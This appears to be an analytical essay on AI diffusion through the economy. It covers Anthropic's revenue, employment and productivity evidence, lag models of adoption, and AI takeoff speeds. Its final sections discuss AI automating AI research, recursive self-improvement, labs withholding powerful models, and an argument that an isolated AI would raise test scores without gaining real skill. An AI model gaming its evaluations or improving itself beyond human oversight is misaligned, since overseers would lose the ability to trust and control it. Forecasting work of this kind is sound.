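Heavy users of AI hand over much more of their work to it. Appel and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's chatbot gave it a whole task in 27 per cent of conversations in late 2024 and in 39 per cent by August 2025. Businesses that connected the model to their own software used it to automate work 77 per cent of the time.

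The product also affects how much people delegate. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. An automatic classifier also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the AI decided for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher when both products ran the same model, Sonnet. The difference is small, but it suggests that a developer can increase delegation without improving the model.

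Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The agents' hours had first exceeded the employees' only in March, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Engineers were making five times as many changes to the company's code as six months before. Anthropic makes AI, and few other firms are as keen to use it, so these figures are better evidence of how much a firm can use AI than of how much most firms do.

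### Anthropic's revenue

Unlike surveys of use, revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for AI. AI companies often report run-rate revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. If a company's run-rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $10 billion over a year, its revenue for that year is only about $3.9 billion, because it earned much less in the early months.

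Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025. Tully reports that its booked revenue grew 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The second quarter of 2026 accounted for $11.6 billion of that.

Revenue growth then slowed, from about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 per cent in the third. At that quarterly rate, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

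Most of this growth cannot have come from the spread of AI to new firms. The share of American firms using AI rose by a factor of 1.4 in about a year, while Anthropic's revenue rose more than tenfold. Some of the money must have come from rivals' customers, but existing users also began to spend much more, which surveys of whether firms use AI don't measure. The number of businesses paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 by the time of its prospectus in October 2026.

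### Jobs

Early studies found almost no effect on employment. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and compared their answers with official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but their pay and hours hardly changed.

More recent surveys of firms give a similar result. In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it and 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it. Tabarrok notes that weighting the answers by firm size hardly changes them. But Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on adapting to it were more likely to report job cuts. The overall effect on employment could therefore stay near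 zero for some time and then change as more firms adopt AI this extensively.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical employees fell from 21 per cent in early 2025 to 14 per cent, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The company was growing quickly, so the number of junior employees may not have fallen.

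Evidence from the wider labour market is weaker. The newsletter Decided describes a study by Anthropic researchers that found no measurable rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. The study also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 per cent less likely to find a job in exposed occupations, but that result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers gave several other possible explanations.

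### Productivity and GDP

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity at their firms over the previous three years. One reason may be light use. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI had let them do three hours' work in that time, the gain would have been less than 4 per cent of a forty-hour week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. An output gain of less than 0.3 per cent a year across the whole economy would be hard to see in GDP figures.

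McKinsey's 2026 survey is more positive. According to Benaich, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had raised their organisation's profits at least slightly. These answers are impressions, since respondents couldn't know what profits would have been without AI.

The J-curve could explain why so few firms report a gain in productivity, because firms that are reorganising often look less productive at first. If there is a J-curve, it probably applies only to the minority of firms that have begun to rebuild their work around AI. Most of the firms using AI last winter had not reorganised anything, so they had made little hidden investment that could raise their productivity later.

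### Is AI too weak or are firms too slow?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected slow diffusion as the explanation for AI's small effect outside coding, calling it "cope". He wrote that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small. He argued that the shortfall showed that the models of 2025 lacked abilities that most jobs need.

This was an exaggeration even at the time. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, which fits the rough figure in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a shortfall of four orders of magnitude would put AI revenue at $3 billion. Anthropic alone had a run-rate of about $10 billion, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company would end 2025 above $20 billion.

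AI companies could expect to collect only part of this sum, as with the world's wage bill. If AI did all of these workers' work at a tenth of the price, the companies would earn $3 trillion. The table shows how many times larger AI companies' revenue would have to be to reach each benchmark.

| Revenue at a yearly rate | To reach $30 trillion | To reach $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025: $10 billion | 3,000 times | 300 times |
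| Anthropic and OpenAI, end of 2025: $30 billion | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026: $68 billion | 440 times | 44 times |

Patel also predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. If Anthropic keeps growing by 47 per cent a quarter, its annualised revenue alone will pass $200 billion in 2027. He may therefore have been right about which abilities AI lacked but too cautious about how soon people would pay for the ones it had.

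Low revenue doesn't show which explanation is correct, since slow adoption by firms and weak AI would both produce it. Patel observes that models are getting more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate pessimists predict. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same observation as evidence of slow diffusion.

Comparing results across firms is one way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose ten accountancy firms buy the same AI. If the AI is too weak, all ten save perhaps 3 per cent of their costs, and a better model raises this to 10 per cent at every firm without any of them reorganising. If the firms are too slow to reorganise, the one that has done so saves 30 per cent while the other nine save 3 per cent, and a better model does little for the nine until they reorganise too.

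Comparing firms gives some support to the view that AI will spread slowly. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. The companies could all buy the same models, so those that had not reorganised were presumably missing some of the benefit. But the companies do different kinds of work, and AI may be better at the work of those that gained most.

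Evidence from some of the same programmers using older and newer AI tools favours Patel. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. METR thinks the second result may understate the benefit, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If the improvement is real, better tools and more practice turned a slowdown into a speed-up without any change in how a company was run.

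Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees at Anthropic produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Employees also began working on harder problems as soon as a new model came out. But Anthropic was changing its organisation at the same time, so better AI may not be the only cause.

If organisations were the main obstacle to adoption, small firms should be ahead, because a firm with three employees has no procurement department and few old systems. In Willison's chart of the Census data, however, 23.3 per cent of firms with one to four employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250. This is weak evidence against slow diffusion, because a large firm counts as using AI if just one of its hundreds of employees does. If every worker had a 10 per cent chance of using AI, 27 per cent of three-person firms would have a user, and so would practically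 every firm of 250. On that reading, either large firms use AI surprisingly little or the people who answer the survey don't know whether their colleagues use it.

Programming has low barriers too, because a programmer can try AI alone, test the result within minutes and undo a mistake. AI is also especially good at programming, so its rapid spread there fits both explanations. Health care has high barriers, but 27.6 per cent of health and social care businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the average for all firms. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar clinics. Both are strictly regulated, but far more of the work in a nursing home is physical, which suggests that AI's abilities matter at least as much as regulation.

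Patel was probably right that AI's lack of ability was the main obstacle for most jobs in 2025, but slow organisations seem to become a bigger obstacle as the models improve. At Anthropic, where employees have some of the best AI in the world and strong encouragement to use it, agents spent 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Employees now spend more time supervising agents, and the typical employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic's researchers expect the wider economy to take years to catch up with what AI can do. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that they cite legal limits, the difficulty of integrating AI and the need for human oversight.

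### From today's AI to AGI

The employment figures are a poor guide to the effects of AGI. In the earlier consultant example, an AI that did two of her three tasks made her more valuable, but one that could also run client meetings better than her would replace her. AI that can do most of a job may therefore have almost no effect on employment until it can do the rest. Patel adds that the best people in a profession produce a disproportionate share of its value. AI might then earn little when it matches an average professional and suddenly earn a great deal once it matches the best.

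How quickly people have started using AI is more relevant, but it could mislead in either direction. People should adopt AGI faster than they adopted chatbots, because it would be far more useful. But opposition from workers could slow it down. Most workers have so far known AI as a tool that helps them, and if only a tenth of the firms using it have given it a task that an employee used to do, few workers have yet had a reason to oppose it.

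The delays at Anthropic would shrink only if AGI needed less supervision. Suppose an agent takes ten hours to do a job and spends eight of them waiting for people. Making the agent infinitely fast would only cut the job to eight hours, while halving the number of questions it asks would cut it to six. AGI should be able to answer many of those questions itself, but an employer might still want to approve the important decisions.

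Tasks that AI can already do from start to finish are probably the best guide to how quickly it will spread after AGI. A product design team at Anthropic used to write short text for the company's website, including the greetings users see. In spring 2026, the team began using AI to write this text, and its members moved to writing prompts and tests for the AI. The change took months rather than years, but the company wanted it and had other work for the people involved.

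## How wide could the gap between capability and use become?

A design team can hand one task to AI within months, but an economy contains millions of teams, and sceptics often say that AGI would take twenty years to spread through them. Cunningham accepts the twenty years for the sake of argument, but replies that if potential output doubled every year, even an economy that adopted AI slowly would soon grow at an unprecedented rate. Such an economy would also leave most of AI's capability unused.

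### A twenty-year lag with yearly doubling

Cunningham treats the twenty years as a half-life. If potential output stopped rising, firms would close half of the gap between potential and actual output in twenty years, closing about 3.5 per cent of the remaining gap each year. He calls this a very conservative reading of the historical research. The table shows how potential and actual output change if both start at 1 and potential then doubles every year.

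| Years since the start | Potential output | Actual output | Share of potential in use | Growth in output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 7% | 64% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 4.8% | 99% |

Growth is barely noticeable in the first year because there is hardly any gap to close. By the fifth year, the gap is so large that 3.5 per cent of it roughly equals the economy's initial output. Cunningham writes that output would roughly double every year from then on. He is right that growth eventually reaches about that rate, but his date is a few years too early, since growth doesn't pass 90 per cent until the ninth year.

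The same reasoning works for any speeds. Let D be the time in years that potential output takes to double, and H the half-life of the gap. If P is potential output and Y is actual output, then

yearly rise in Y = (0.69 ÷ H) × (P − Y)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which turns a half-life or a doubling time into a yearly rate. Potential grows at a rate of 0.69 ÷ D. The share of potential in use, s, stops changing once actual output grows at the same rate, which happens when

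0.69 ÷ D = (0.69 ÷ H) × (1 − s) ÷ s

and therefore

s = D ÷ (D + H)

With D at 1 and H at 20, the economy ends up using one twenty-first of its potential, or just under 5 per cent. If it used more than that, the gap would be too small to keep output growing as fast as potential, and the share it uses would fall. In this model, a longer lag leaves more of the potential unused and delays the acceleration, but it doesn't change the eventual growth rate.

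### When potential grows more slowly

Now suppose that potential doubles every ten years and that firms close half of the gap in five. The economy ends up using two thirds of its potential and growing by about 7 per cent a year. It uses a much larger share of its potential than Cunningham's economy does, but it is further behind. Its output equals the potential of almost six years earlier, compared with about four and a half years earlier in Cunningham's economy. When potential doubles every year, an economy can use less than a twentieth of it and still be only a few years behind.

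A lag slows growth far more when potential output stops rising. Suppose AGI doubles potential output once, and scarce inputs then prevent any further increase. If the gap between actual and potential output halves every twenty years, half of the gain is still unused after twenty years and a quarter after forty. Output grows by an average of only 2 per cent a year over the first twenty years, and growth slows as the gap closes.

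Explosive growth in potential, at 30 per cent a year, falls between these extremes. With a half-life of twenty years, potential would be 3.7 times its starting level after five years, but output would have risen by only 18 per cent. That averages 3.3 per cent a year, a rate the United States has often achieved without AGI. In the eleventh year, however, output would grow by about 21 per cent. A slow start would therefore be poor evidence that growth would stay slow.

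### Can firms keep closing the same share of the gap?

Cunningham's reply assumes that firms close the same share of the gap every year, however wide it becomes. Economists have long made this assumption. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1965) used it to argue that education helps an economy catch up with the best available technology. But no economy has ever had to catch up with a potential that doubles every year. In Cunningham's example, firms have to add about 1,600 times as much output in the tenth year as in the first.

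Other assumptions about adoption give completely different results. In each row of the table, potential output doubles every year and output starts at 1.

| How adoption works | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Firms close about 3.5% of the gap each year | 2.3 | 49 |
| About 3.5% of the remaining firms convert each year, and then use every improvement at once | 5.9 | 301 |
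| Output can grow by at most 10% a year | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Output rises each year by 5% of its starting level | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Nobody uses an improvement until it is 20 years old | 1 | 1 |

The second row is more favourable to fast growth than Cunningham's assumption. In his equation, every improvement starts its own twenty-year half-life, as if a firm had to reorganise for each new model. But a firm that has already fitted AI into its systems may be able to switch to a better model in an afternoon. In the second row, only 29 per cent of firms have converted by the tenth year, but they produce nearly all output.

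In the fourth row, institutions can absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, and Cunningham's argument fails. Growth falls from 5 per cent a year to just over 3 per cent, and after ten years the economy uses about a seventh of 1 per cent of its potential. A regulator's office might work like this if its staff can assess only twenty new uses of AI a year. A model that makes a thousand new uses possible would then lengthen the queue without speeding up approvals.

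The last row may be closest to what people mean when they say that a technology takes twenty years to spread. Output would not rise at all for twenty years, and would then double every year. Most technologies fall somewhere between a fixed delay and a half-life, because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve and starts slowly, whereas with a half-life it is fastest at the beginning. The shape of the curve matters a great deal here, because when potential doubles every year, 97 per cent of it is less than five years old. How much of it the economy uses therefore depends almost entirely on how many firms adopt an improvement in its first few years, when adoption has usually been slowest.

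Recent experience doesn't fit the idea that the economy absorbs a fixed amount of AI each year. Anthropic's revenue rose more than tenfold in a year, so its customers could clearly absorb much more in the second year than in the first. But they started from a very low level, and an S-shaped curve also multiplies rapidly at first. AGI could do much of the work of converting firms, which would let them absorb more each year as the number of AI workers grew, but voters, judges and managers would have no more hours for making decisions.

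The most realistic assumption is probably a mixture, in which some firms keep up with each improvement while hospitals and courts change by a limited amount each year. A growing share of output would then come from the firms that keep up, so the economy's average lag would be a poor guide to its growth.

### Who would pay for the unused potential?

Cunningham's reply also assumes that potential keeps doubling no matter how little of it firms use. In his example, potential grows because the number of AGIs doubles every year from 100 million, so it would have to rise from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion in the fifth year. If each AI worker needs one chip, at the $50,000 per chip estimated from the Indiana data centre, the 1.6 billion added that year would cost $80 trillion. Even at 2.3 times its present output of about $30 trillion a year, the American economy could not pay for those chips, let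 alone for the factories and roads that so many workers would need.

Much cheaper chips would help, but investors would also have little reason to buy them, because an economy that used 7 per cent of its potential would leave most of its AI workers idle. The gap would narrow whether the owners of those workers cut prices, which would speed up adoption, or stopped buying chips, which would slow the growth of potential. A long adoption lag could reduce growth more than Cunningham's calculation suggests, because output that firms fail to produce cannot fund the next year's expansion.

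If the number of AI workers doubled each year but the rest of the economy's capital stayed the same, potential would rise by 59 per cent a year. With the same twenty-year half-life, output would be about 1.5 times its starting level after five years and would grow by 26 per cent in the sixth year. That is much slower than in Cunningham's example but still faster than any large economy has ever grown.

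Better software can widen the gap without leaving any chips idle. A firm can keep its chips fully occupied while using a very capable model only for simple tasks, so that most of the model's ability goes unused. A very wide gap could therefore last for years if it came from AI getting better, but probably not if it came from companies building more AI than anyone wanted to use.

### The 69 years between two forecasts

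The two dates from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, seem to imply the widest gap of all. They could be read as a forecast that AI will take 69 years to go from being able to do all work to actually doing it. Sarma and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that the later date requires "not just capability but also economic deployment".

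In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the two dates can't be read as the time adoption would take. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the dates should be nearly the same.

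The two dates have been more than sixty years apart in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues have run since 2016, and they don't know why the gap is so large. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the questions led up to the final date differently. Those asked about the automation of labour first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may make automation seem further away than thinking about tasks in general. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

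An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that some researchers may not have thought of physical work unless the question mentioned occupations, or may have included adoption despite the instructions. If many included adoption, part of the 69 years would reflect beliefs about diffusion, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much.

An even smaller change in wording also moved the dates. Grace and colleagues gave half of the researchers a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each one, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Because the forecast depends so much on how the question is asked, it is a weak basis for any estimate of a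 lag.

The dates are also old. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster in a 2025 survey expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. That milestone leaves out physical work, and people who enter AI forecasting surveys may expect faster progress than most researchers do.

### Alexander's ten years

Alexander, by contrast, forecasts diffusion directly. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives an even chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. He doesn't say when the chance would reach 75 per cent, because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

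His ten-year estimate comes from a rough comparison with the personal computer. He estimates that PCs took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure he considers, including the revenue of the companies that sell it, so he halves the figure. This is a reasonable guess, though revenue can also grow because existing customers buy more, as many of Anthropic's did.

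Like Byrnes and Patel, he thinks AGI could shorten the lag by managing its own introduction. His main reason for expecting a longer lag is regulation, which accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on more than ten years. But he points out that even Waymo's self-driving cars have faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. Some jobs will need no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere.

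If AI could do 90 per cent of jobs, and went from doing none to doing half of all jobs in ten years, the lag model implies a half-life of about eight and a half years. Amodei's figure of one to five years for revenue to reach the trillions would be quicker still, though he is measuring money rather than jobs.

Alexander's median estimate is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. In most of the futures he imagines, such AI therefore exists before firms have finished adopting human-level AI. The gap between capability and use would be widening even as firms took on more AI workers.

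### What economists expect

Economists expect a longer lag and far less growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and respondents were told that regulation or difficulties with integration could delay its use.

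On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, the median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 per cent in the forecast across all scenarios. The median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent. The economists were far from certain, and their typical range for the rapid scenario was 1 to 7 per cent.

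In the rapid scenario, the median economist also expected generative AI to assist with 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. The share of hours without AI would therefore halve, from 76 to 38 per cent, in the twenty years that Cunningham assumes. Assisting with an hour's work is much less than doing it, but this evidence suggests that economists and Cunningham roughly agree on the length of the lag.

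If firms closed the gap with a half-life of twenty years from 2030, and potential grew by 30 per cent a year, output would be growing by about 28 per cent a year in the late 2040s. For output to grow at the 3.5 per cent economists forecast, potential would have to grow by only about 6 per cent a year. Economists most often gave slow diffusion as their reason for expecting modest growth, citing electricity, cars and PCs. In the lag model, slow diffusion cannot explain their forecast for the 2040s unless potential also grows fairly slowly or institutions can absorb only a limited amount of change.

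Some of their other reasons do imply slow growth in potential. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists among them shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population, trade wars and tasks for which firms would still need people. Several respondents doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10 per cent, because none ever has. The survey's website showed past growth figures prominently, which Karger and colleagues think may have drawn forecasts towards those figures.

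Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which scenario for AI progress would happen accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation, while disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16 per cent. Nearly all of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

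This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim about the scenarios in the survey, but none of those scenarios describes AGI in his sense. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most tasks but not all, so two economists could both have it in mind and still imagine very different sets of remaining tasks. Karger and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the apparent disagreement about economics. An economist who thinks people will still be needed for a tenth of all work in 2050 can expect potential output to grow slowly, and so can agree with Cunningham both about the twenty-year lag and about what would happen if AI could do everything.

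## What does the speed of adoption imply for takeoff?

If firms took twenty years to adopt AGI, AI could keep improving in the meantime, so everyone else might have less than twenty years to prepare. How much time they had would depend on whether developers needed wide adoption to improve their systems.

### Two measures of takeoff

Christiano measures takeoff by world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the world's recent rate.

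Bostrom measures takeoff by the growth in AI's ability from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, he thought takeoff would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years).

The same takeoff could be slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. This would happen if world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again in 2035, while AI went from human level to superintelligence in one week of 2033.

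The result of Christiano's test depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows. A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the arithmetic for AI that can replace people in any work. Suppose people produce 1 unit a year and AI's output triples every year. When AI also produces 1 unit, the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, the first one-year doubling. Four years before the total reached 2, AI produced only about 0.01 units, so the total almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this takeoff just counts as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would take the total from 1.125 to 2.25. The takeoff would then be fast, because AI would have added only an eighth to output before that doubling began.

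An adoption lag can delay a fast takeoff without making it slow. If potential output rose tenfold a year and firms took twenty years to close half of any given gap between actual and potential output, actual output would still rise by 10 per cent in the first year and more than double in the second.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and he thought a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected weaker AI to transform the economy before AGI arrived. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

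The best counterargument Christiano knew of was that humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees despite being closely related. If AI just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the economy would change suddenly once AGI arrived. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as they can.

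Christiano's argument also holds only if firms adopt the weaker AI promptly. If banks and hospitals take ten years to put each generation of AI to work, and AGI follows three years after its nearest predecessor, that predecessor will not have had time to double economic output. If AGI then managed its own introduction, as Byrnes expects, output could jump suddenly. Slow adoption before AGI therefore makes a fast economic takeoff more likely. Christiano considered the objection that AGI would be much quicker to deploy than earlier AI. He answered that AI just short of AGI could be deployed at an intermediate speed, but this helps his argument only if AI stays at that level long enough for firms to put it to use.

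### What an outsider would see

AI's abilities and its adoption can each be fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

| AI's abilities | Adoption | What someone outside the AI companies would see |
|---|---|---|
| Improve fast | Fast | Record economic growth, new firms overtaking old ones within a year or two, and jobs changing faster than people can retrain |
| Improve fast | Slow | Astonishing test results and discoveries, but workplaces and growth figures that look much as before |
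| Improve slowly | Fast | Much the same AI turning up in nearly every job, and a rise in productivity that levels off once everyone has it |
| Improve slowly | Slow | Slightly better products each year, and changes at work as gradual as those that followed the PC |

Fast adoption is easy to notice, but when adoption is slow, economic statistics may not show whether AI is improving quickly. If adoption always took twenty years, for example, output would be the same for those twenty years whether AI had become slightly or vastly better than people.

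The evidence from 2026 fits the second row best, because AI has improved quickly but three quarters of American firms do not report using it. But Anthropic's revenue fits the first row better, because it has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI.

### What developers need from the rest of the economy

AI can keep improving quickly while adoption stays slow only if developers can manage without many customers. Developers most obviously need money for compute, which investors can supply for a while. Ignoring other costs, Anthropic could pay its average compute bill for two years from its cash and the money from its share sale, even if every customer left. That money would outlast a capability takeoff of months, but developers would need customers or extraordinarily patient investors to get through a ten-year one.

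Developers also need the chips and electricity that the rest of the economy produces. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and that AI had gained a major new ability, such as fluent language, about once every three orders of magnitude. He thought that compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and their suppliers took up a sizeable share of world output. If so, AI might gain only one more major ability before developers needed a bigger economy to go further.

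This is one reason Besiroglu and Erdil expect explosive growth but doubt that AI could set it off by improving itself in a laboratory. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved to cities. He expects AI, too, to be one of many changes that depend on each other. Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

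The estimate assumes that new abilities come mainly from more compute. If better algorithms could produce them instead, a developer would depend much less on the size of the economy.

### AI that does AI research

A developer can also use its AI without selling it, by having it help develop its successor. The researcher Tom Davidson included this possibility in a model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like Bostrom, he measured takeoff by what AI is able to do rather than how much it is used. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

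Davidson's model is based on "effective compute", which multiplies the amount of computing by the quality of the algorithms. If a developer triples its compute in a year and finds algorithms that make each calculation four times as useful, its effective compute rises twelvefold. If its customers left and it could not buy more chips, its effective compute could still rise fourfold, provided researchers could find those algorithms with the chips they had.

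In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in less than three years, and a 25 per cent chance that this would take less than one year, assuming that AGI arrives this century. He expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so by the time it could do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research, which would speed up the rest of the takeoff. For AI research alone, he gave about a 30 per cent chance that going from 20 to 100 per cent automation would take less than three years.

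These estimates are old, but three years is short compared with most of the estimates of the adoption lag. If the half-life is eight and a half years, which fits Alexander's forecast, firms would hand over only about a fifth of the work in three years, even if AI could do all of it from the start.

Using a product to improve the product doesn't always speed things up much. *Superintelligence 6* imagines that Google makes web searches 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save only 0.05 per cent of it. Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point at which an AI's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. He describes the speed of improvement as

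rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

If AI doubles research effort while the remaining problems become 50 per cent harder, improvement speeds up by a third. After crossover, better AI also increases research effort, so improvement could keep accelerating unless the difficulty rose just as fast.

Google DeepMind did not seem to have reached crossover in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the long-run trend, but it attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

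Programming may no longer be the main bottleneck. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, a laboratory will need more chips or better-chosen experiments to go much faster, even if AI writes the code very quickly.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process ran by itself. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. His claim and the October report could both be true, because AI might help a company release more models without making its best model improve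 any faster. The October report suggests that progress still depended on resources the company had to buy, and the November interview suggests that this may be starting to change.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave stronger evidence that AI could improve without wide adoption. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Amazon's data centre in Indiana could perform that many in less than two days at full speed. A developer with such a data centre could therefore train many new models without earning more revenue. But researchers also need compute to discover and test better algorithms, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource"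 for AI research.

Developers may also decide not to sell their best models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal would delay its adoption just as a government ban on release would.

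A model that an AI company withheld would bring in no revenue directly, but it could help the company make weaker models to sell. The company would then still depend on customers for money, while the public saw less and less of what the company's AI could do.

### Practice that a laboratory cannot provide

An AI that improved mainly inside a laboratory might become good only at the work laboratories do. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in most other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would keep raising its test scores while learning much less about the work the tests were meant to represent.

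Reed argues that skill comes from practice, and that developers lack the data for AI to practise most jobs. Like Patel, he treats programming as an exception because code records the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, so training AI on it is like teaching a computer chess from commentary instead of from games. Learning more efficiently from data would not help if the right data did not exist. Simulations would not help much either, because a simulated customer reflects only what its designer knows about customers, whereas a company finds out what people will pay for by offering it to them.

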